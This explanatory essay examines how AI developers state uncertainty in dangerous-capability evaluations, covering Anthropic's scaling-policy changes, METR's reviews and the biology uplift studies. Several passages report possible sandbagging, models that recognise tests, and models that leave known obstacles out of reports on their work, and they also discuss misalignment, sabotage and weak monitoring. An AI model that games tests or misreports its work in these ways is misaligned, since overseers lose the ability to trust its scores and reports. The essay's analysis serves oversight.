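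Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons, but it eventually concluded that the model had not. In October 2026, Google said that Gemini 4 Argon might be *approaching* certain thresholds, which was a weaker statement than OpenAI's about Astra.

In February 2026, Anthropic formally ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed that capability threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required a detailed argument about the risks from a model with goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its safety decisions wouldn't rest entirely on a rule-out it found increasingly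 hard to make.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's first policy used capability thresholds to trigger its own safeguards. The company also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could take the evidence to governments, which might then require the same safeguards, and to competitors, which might adopt them.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that this had mostly not happened. Models had clearly come close to the thresholds, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had passed them, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so those tests could no longer show whether the models were over the threshold. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic had applied safeguards to its own models, but its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by everyone else.

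The zone is wide because the two decisions need different amounts of evidence. A developer might add a filter to its own product if there is a 1% chance that it is dangerous. A government asked to impose costs on a whole industry might want a chance closer to 80%. The chance could rise from 2% to 60%, making the model a far more serious problem, without any result that satisfied the government.

Anthropic mentioned two other obstacles. American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. In a report, the research organization RAND called a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably take help from national security agencies.

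### What version 3 changed

Anthropic responded with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to carry out only its own plans regardless of what competitors do.

For weapons that already exist, protections under Anthropic's new policy largely don't depend on test results. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Because it will protect its latest model either way, it doesn't have to establish whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

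For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. It replaced its lists of required controls for future levels with this general standard because it doesn't think anyone can yet specify which tests or safeguards will be right. But it does not commit to meeting the standard on its own, and its commitments at these levels are mostly to particular projects, monitoring and disclosure.

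One threshold now covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could *plausibly* carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Because the definition includes this uncertainty, a developer reaches the threshold when it can no longer rule out such sabotage. At that stage, its safety argument may be fairly simple and depend mostly on what the model can't do, but it should add other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

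Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, version 3 of the policy also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, which Anthropic had found so hard to rule out for that model. It kept only a much higher threshold, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the company also stopped promising the detailed argument that went with the lower threshold. Removing a threshold just as models approach it looks bad, even if the threshold was a poor one. The higher threshold has been hard to define too. Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July, when it conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

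Instead of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report. The company might decide to proceed even though AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. If competitors' behavior is a major reason for that decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

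Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will hold back its own such model until it can make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. The company acknowledges that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell whether either condition applies. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to act when it was uncertain about a model, but these commitments let it continue when it is uncertain about competitors, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

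### When precaution is expensive

The rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4 works well when safeguards impose little burden. Anthropic reported that it introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. An unnecessary filter uses some computing power and mistakenly blocks questions from a few biologists, which is much less harmful than missing a danger that could be catastrophic. The rule also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because a company can drop the safeguards if it proves its model harmless.

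The calculation changes at higher levels. Suppose the only adequate safeguard is to stop training new models for two years, and the developer thinks a missed danger would be only five times worse than an unnecessary stop. By that estimate, it should stop if the chance of danger is above about 17%. But if its policy requires it to act unless it has ruled the capability out, and it counts the capability as ruled out only when the chance is below 1%, it has to stop even when the chance is 2%. Anyone who thinks that is a mistake has a strong motive to conclude that the chance is below 1%.

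According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic changed its policy partly because the old one rewarded the company for not declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold. This problem is worst in the middle state, where the evidence leaves the most room for judgment. A developer under such pressure could wrongly rule out a capability without being dishonest, by interpreting each doubtful result slightly favorably.

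Outsiders also give less weight to a precautionary announcement than to a finding that a model is dangerous. If a company treats ten models in a row as dangerous and no harm follows, the public may decide that the company exaggerates the risk, even if the safeguards prevented the harm. A company that wants others to act therefore has to keep looking for evidence after it has protected its own model, when it no longer has an urgent reason to pay for the research.

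### Critics and defenders of the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people relied on. He recalls that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had told a skeptic that the policy set very clear conditions for a pause. Oliver Habryka, another critic, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some people accepted Anthropic's continued development of powerful models because they believed it would stop if safeguards weren't ready. Mowshowitz expects that when models pass dangerous-capability tests, even Anthropic will fall back on its general impressions.

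Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the previous version allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. So the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note that the company did little to correct that impression.

Defenders and critics of Anthropic's policy change partly agree. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but insisted that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz thought it better to announce the change early than to break the commitment quietly later. Sam Bowman of Anthropic defended the new policy as an attempt to find the firm commitments that would do the most good, after the company had misjudged how willing governments would be to act.

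Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change but became more positive. They reason that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to play down the extra risk, or dropped the commitment and explained why. They prefer the last option. They credit Anthropic with keeping all its existing safeguards and reporting on models it uses only internally. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that competitors will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

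They also argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. This is a fair reply to Anthropic's complaint that its public case was weak, since a company that gives up revenue is more convincing than one that publishes a worried report. But the strength of that signal would depend on the evidence. A government that saw only ambiguous test results might conclude that the company was too cautious, and a competitor might see an opportunity.

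A developer could keep more of the old rule by matching the precaution to the evidence. It might add filters and tighter monitoring as soon as it can't rule a capability out, restrict access when there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability, and stop training at 30%. But the most expensive safeguards often take the longest to build, so the developer would have to start on them while the chance still looked small. It would also have to quantify that chance. Anthropic used a probabilistic model to estimate how its biology results would translate to the real world, but it didn't publish a probability that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

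## How system cards and risk reports state their uncertainty

When a developer doesn't publish a probability that its model has a dangerous capability, outsiders have to judge from the rest of the report how sure the developer was. They may not even be able to tell what the developer concluded, because a sentence such as "the model remained below our threshold of concern" could mean only that the tests triggered no warning, or that the developer has ruled the capability out.

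### What a reader needs

To tell an alarm that hasn't gone off from a clearance, a reader needs to know:

- the threshold, and why the developer put it there;
- what result would have changed the developer's conclusion;
- the number of trials, and the interval around the score;
- how much effort testers put into elicitation;
- which tests the decision depended on, if there were several.

The second item is probably the most useful, because if no possible score would have changed the developer's mind, the test played no part in the decision. The last item matters because a long report may describe thirty tests, and without it, a reader who finds a serious flaw in one test can't tell whether the conclusion depends on that test.

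The developer in the network example could have covered all this in a paragraph. It could have reported that its model broke into 4 of 40 simulated networks, with one attempt at each and standard tools, so the 95% upper limit on its success rate under those conditions was about 21%. It could have added that it set the threshold at 20 networks because security consultants thought a model at that level could do a junior attacker's job, that it would reconsider if an outside team got the model into 12 networks, and that it had relied on no other test. The official who had to decide about the weights would have noticed that the model had only one attempt at each network, while people who download a model can try as often as they like.

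### Three biology sections, scored

Under STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developers should report nearly everything on that list. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. All three reports predate STREAM, so the scores show what the companies chose to disclose without it.

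When each criterion is scored on the best example in any of the three reports, the reports together met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full. They met far fewer for individual tests. For its best-documented test, the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least in part, and the Claude report met 11 of 23. The companies could therefore improve their reports considerably by copying one another's practices, as their treatment of the same virology test shows.

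| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| An example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would overturn the conclusion | No | No | No |

The last row applies to Anthropic even though the company published rule-out limits for several tests of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic judged the evidence as a whole, and it gave Claude Sonnet 4 the lower safety level even though that model exceeded the limits on some tests. Readers knew what would count against the model on each test, but not what combination of results would have changed the decision.

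Leaving out human scores can hide how capable a model is. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than those models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. Even so, readers who saw the expert scores would want to know why DeepMind thought the model was safe, which they might not think to ask if they saw only the Gemini scores.

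The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 a multiple-choice version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation. But anyone who relied on the first pair of scores for early warning would have concluded that nothing had changed.

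### Who tested, with what access, and how many times

A score also depends on the circumstances of the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report cover six things: who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also recommends that evaluators justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

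The researchers scored 20 reports on each of these nine points. The reports came from developers and outside evaluators and were published between 2023 and 2025. A report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on their limitations (1.30) and on what they tested (1.25), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and on how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access and resources, and 17 gave none about how evaluators were chosen and paid.

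The low score for access is the more serious problem for a rule-out. An evaluator with three days and a model that refuses dangerous requests will find much less than one with three months and a model without safeguards. Readers who don't know what access the evaluator had can't judge a finding of no dangerous capability. Who paid the evaluator matters more when the conclusion relies heavily on judgment.

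The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so an evaluator could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had checked the work and explaining why. Four documents from Google DeepMind scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so thoroughness varied a good deal within one company. Staufer and colleagues also want evaluators to name the changes that would make their results obsolete, such as heavy fine-tuning or a new use for the model. Readers would then know how long a rule-out is supposed to last.

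Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* includes a reporting template with 22 fields for a developer to fill in before citing a clean result in a safety case. The fields include the exact numbers of trials and harmful outputs, counted in the same unit, and how often the procedure succeeds on a model known to be dangerous. The developer also has to give the smallest difference they set out to detect and the strongest claim the test can support.

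Developers usually leave even the simplest of these fields empty. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harmful output. That result is presumably the Claude 2 figure of 4 cases in 328, which counts prompts rather than responses. None of the nine gave the correlation between trials.

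Exact counts matter because very different evidence can be reported as the same rounded percentage. A developer could describe both 0 harmful outputs in 110 trials and 9 in 1,000 as "under 1%". The 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 2.7% in the first case and 1.6% in the second, so the second test gives stronger assurance that the rate is low.

Kaur writes that laboratories already hold all the data the template requires. This is true of the counts, which are easy to publish, but less true of the rate at which a procedure succeeds against acceptable models, which Kaur elsewhere calls harder to estimate than the rate for dangerous ones. In the last field, Kaur wants the developer to state whether the danger is too rare for any feasible test to rule out and, if so, to name the other evidence it is relying on. According to Kaur, no developer currently does anything like this.

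### Results without reasons

A report can include many numbers without explaining why they mean that a model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman's June 2025 audit, examines the explanations that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave for their conclusions. Its strongest criticism concerns biology and hacking, where models often scored highly and the companies still concluded that they weren't too dangerous.

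OpenAI reported four biology tests of o3. It wrote that the first was close to saturation, meaning that models scored so well that the test could hardly distinguish them. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would put them over its High threshold. That statement is an early warning, and OpenAI gave evidence for it. Treating o3 as below High requires a rule-out, but OpenAI didn't explain how it knew that o3 was still short of the threshold, leaving readers to assume that the same evidence supported this too.

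DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't yet "consistently or completely" help people through the main bottlenecks to a weapon. It mentioned open-ended probing by testers, but the only results it published were scores on six multiple-choice tests. Outside readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than a human expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger. The two views lead to very different expectations about the next model.

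Anthropic gave more thresholds than the other two, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on. Part of its evidence on Claude Sonnet 4 was that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4. Stein-Perlman points out that a model can be weaker than one that may be dangerous and still be unsafe itself.

The hacking sections had similar gaps. OpenAI reasoned that its models did not do well enough on professional-level challenges, but never stated what score would have been enough. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better on three simulated networks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them, but Anthropic did not give Opus 4's result.

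Anthropic has been inconsistent about LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called its LAB-Bench test saturated and wrote that it no longer considered the test "a valid rule-out evaluation". A few months later, in its report on the Claude 4 models, it used the test again and stated that the models were below the threshold, without repeating the warning or explaining why it no longer applied. The omission mattered more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4, because only Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards. Someone who read only the newer report would have counted the LAB-Bench result as evidence of safety, unaware of Anthropic's earlier warning.

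Stein-Perlman acknowledges that companies may have had good reasons for some of these choices. Anthropic may have changed the test, for example, or given it almost no weight. But explaining this would have taken a sentence or two. Stein-Perlman thinks it should be easy for companies to publish results, interpret them and say what would change their minds, and that better elicitation and real accountability would be harder.

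### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic published its first periodic risk report in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the autonomy evaluations, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to conclude that the model couldn't automate AI research. METR examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

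The central question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have accurately reported that nobody expected the model to meet the threshold. But a 40% chance is far too high for a rule-out. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

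Five of the 16 survey participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in its summary that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a conversation, and one didn't answer.

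Following up only with those five also biases the result, because some people who chose the lowest answer may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

The wording may also have biased the answers. The survey's title mentioned the ASL-4 decision, and its first line described staff members' answers as a main input to it. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do. Because of its own controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR also doubted that people can judge such effects accurately.

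METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation of research, when partial automation might also be dangerous. Suppose AI systems did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results, while people still chose the direction of the research. This would have passed Anthropic's test, but it might speed up progress enough to cause the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

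METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of the model, further information that Anthropic shared privately, and months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

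A reviewer in May could reasonably count the months of public use as evidence, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence in February, when it had to decide whether to release the model. METR had made a similar admission in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. Both reviews therefore support Anthropic's conclusion more than its reasoning.

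### What has changed in the latest reports

Anthropic had begun to admit more doubt in its system cards by then. In the Opus 4.6 card, it conceded that it had under-elicited the model on a test of the model's ability to time harmful actions strategically, enough to undermine its confidence in the result. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* covers this and a related check for sandbagging, in which Anthropic had an AI model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests.

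Readers of that check at least know how many transcripts there were and how Anthropic chose them. Mowshowitz objects that the check works only if a sandbagging model mentions the sandbagging in its visible reasoning. Suppose a check of this size found nothing, and that a model would mention sandbagging in one in ten of the transcripts where it does it. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3% for the share of transcripts that mention sandbagging, but 3% for the share in which it occurs.

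At 186 pages, Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 is far longer than most system cards, and it is easier to argue with. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, consists of eight numbered claims worded to show different degrees of confidence. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe hidden misalignment that shows up in all kinds of situations. It supports this with four weaker claims, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it tried to train misaligned models, the way it trained its new models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" in two of these claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

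Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. But if models recognize tests and behave well in them, both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models become less reassuring. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibilities that abilities jump suddenly with scale and that the models are better at acting covertly than it believes. Readers can therefore see which assumptions to challenge, which they couldn't do with the 2025 reports on biology.

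*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, describes changes since February. Anthropic raised the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also judged in hindsight that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons had been higher than it thought, after discovering that its automated filters had a gap for eleven months. Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low" but was noticeably less sure of that rating because its best tests were saturated.

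OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol, published in late 2026, gives the threshold each model meets for each kind of danger. Both are at Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. Astra, but not Sol, is also at High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI plainly reported several unflattering findings, including that Astra shows more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor and that both models are more likely to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work.

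The biology results are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the models scored slightly lower on the tests for the High level and made small net progress on those for the Critical level. OpenAI already treats the models as High, so the lower scores don't change the safeguards. It is still unclear whether the models have reached Critical. Mowshowitz doubts it but isn't confident, and worries that a model this good at recognizing tests might be deliberately scoring below its ability. To settle this, OpenAI would need to rule out Critical capability in a model whose card gives new reasons to distrust its test scores.

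Companies now write more openly about the weaknesses of their tests, but their willingness to make claims that someone could prove wrong has changed less. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies are still "not in the business" of making structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people have begun to discuss auditing such claims before anyone has agreed on how to measure the risk.

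### METR on the August report

METR has since reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

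That agreement may not last, because an argument that relies on a model's limited ability gets weaker with every release. Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that Anthropic would notice when the argument was no longer true.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on November 5. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early-warning threshold is below the dangerous level. METR answered the two questions separately, which few developers do.

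METR published a longer study of AI progress at Anthropic on the same day. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a company had promised to act once the pace of progress doubled, anyone who saw only the estimate would think it had just reached that point, but the interval shows that it could be well short of it or far past it.

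### Reasons for secrecy, and what reviewers can do about it

Developers have good reasons to leave some details out. A full set of questions about weapons, with model answers, would show an attacker which steps matter most, and a detailed account of elicitation might teach people how to get dangerous help from a model. Published questions can also end up in training data. Developers may also withhold details of how they train their models because those details are useful to competitors.

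Some of these problems are easy to fix. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can publish one example question, with the sensitive parts blacked out, and keep the rest private. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons without publishing any, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. STREAM also accepts confirmation from an outside party in place of details that a developer withholds for security reasons.

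Outside reviewers can provide that confirmation. METR saw the questions and further details of Anthropic's staff survey in the spring and found the company's public summaries generally consistent with them, apart from the missing answer. METR also states in its reviews whether it relied on anything the public can't see. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. A reader can then treat the published evidence as more or less complete without knowing what the companies removed.

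The evidence a company withholds is sometimes less favorable than the evidence it publishes. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the August report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may well have removed them for security reasons, since a list of what its monitors miss would help an attacker. But the public saw a more favorable picture than METR did, and learned of the difference only because METR reported it.

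In November the problem was commercial secrecy. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the longer study, and the company then removed some of the findings that had most influenced their conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). One skeptic replied that the study was missing too much to be convincing. Readers could learn that METR found the evidence persuasive, but they couldn't check whether the evidence justified METR's conclusions.

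The terms of these reviews have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the May and October reviews, though it let METR publish both without redactions. For the November review, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access to its offices and researchers similar to what an employee has.

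All this access depends on the company's goodwill, and Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic's evidence or disputed part of its case in each of its four reviews. Timing is another weakness, because the November review covered the models of July 15, just over 16 weeks earlier. A review at that point can still correct the record on those models, but a warning that they may have crossed an early-warning threshold is much less useful after Anthropic has spent those weeks building the next ones.

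## How decision-makers misread the results

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. A busy official may hear only that METR agreed. Many people who act on evaluation results know them from a headline or a line in a briefing, and some of their mistakes are predictable. For example, many readers take "no significant difference" to mean that there was no difference.

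### OpenAI's tripwire

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports a test of whether GPT-4 helped people find information about biological threats. It describes the test as a possible "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five research tasks, and graders who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy. With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher on average and the students 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and gave no confidence interval for either in its text.

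OpenAI summed up its finding as "at most a mild uplift". "At most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant result doesn't provide. With about 25 people in each of the groups being compared, the study could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. If the biologists' difference had only just reached significance in a single one-sided test, its 95% interval would have run from about −0.2 to +1.9 points on a ten-point scale, and a gain of 1.9 points may not be mild.

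Whether the result was significant also depended on how OpenAI analyzed it. The company compared the groups on five measures, for each of five tasks and both kinds of participant. At the usual 5% level, about two or three of those 50 comparisons would look significant by chance, so OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction. It added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics objected to the correction.

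The correction was reasonable for 50 separate comparisons. But total accuracy is an obvious single measure for an alarm, and if OpenAI had chosen it in advance, the same answers from the 100 people could have counted as a warning.

OpenAI acknowledged that ordinary significance tests guard mainly against false positives, while a false negative may do far more harm when the aim is to detect danger. It also hadn't settled how large an increase should cause concern. When it tried 8 out of 10 as a threshold, more participants with GPT-4 than without it scored that high on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. The scoring may also have hidden some progress, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer.

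The study therefore supported a modest early warning that GPT-4 may have helped biologists find information, by an amount nobody had measured well, and that later models needed a closer look. OpenAI wrote that future systems might give malicious people sizable benefits. The headline of The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* ended "but says it probably won't happen", though the article reported OpenAI's caution that the finding was inconclusive.

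### RAND's planning exercise

In the same month, RAND published a study of a similar question, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Eight specialists judged whether the plans were feasible, and Mouton, Lucas and Guest, who ran the study, combined the specialists' scores into a single rating on a nine-point scale.

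Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

RAND reported no interval, but one calculated from its published scores runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points. The data are therefore consistent with chatbots making plans much worse or raising an average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3. RAND estimated that it could have detected a change of about one point, and that it would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22 points.

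The teams also varied a lot for reasons unrelated to chatbots. One extra team, whose members were skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24, though fewer specialists judged its plan. RAND attributed the score to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature rather than to help from the model.

Mouton and colleagues drew two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. They wrote that planning such an attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the chatbots available in summer 2023, but also that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Twelve plans are enough to support the second statement. The first has some support, since no plan scored as satisfactory, but that was equally true of the teams without chatbots. The task may simply have been hard, or the researchers may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers,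 as Mouton and colleagues conceded.

The public conclusion was broader than the finding. In the report, Mouton and colleagues suggested that chatbots "do not substantially increase the risks associated with biological weapon attack planning". According to Walsh, RAND's conclusion on publication was that they "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". That version leaves out "substantially" and "planning", and Walsh thought it might overstate the results. The news site DailyAI found it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan, though it quoted Mouton's warning that future models might do better.

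### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work instead of plans. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks without instruction. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

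The researchers had registered in advance that their main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded at all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI cutting beginners' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The interval is wide because very few beginners succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

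Suppose an official thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double beginners' odds of success or to do nothing. If she then learned only that the result wasn't significant, she should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40%. If the alternative were a tripling, she should put it at about 22%. (Both figures assume the usual 5% rate of false alarms.)

Whether the trial rules out a worrying amount of help depends on the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 excludes a fivefold effect for beginners like these, but not a doubling. The upper limit is also just below 2.8, the threshold Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic was scoring written plans.

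The secondary results lean slightly toward AI being useful. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The step results are weaker evidence than they seem because they aren't independent. Someone who never starts a task misses every step in it. On the core task of keeping cells alive, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

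Hong and colleagues and Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, both interpreted the results fairly. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. Active Site wrote in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that it had "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

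The Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that AI models "provided no significant uplift". That is accurate in the statistical sense, but many other readers will take it to mean no uplift worth mentioning. The article did give the number of successes, so a careful reader could see how little data there was. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans searched participants' conversations with the models for an explanation. Their findings, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, are useful, but the title assumes that the models gave no uplift, which the trial hadn't established.

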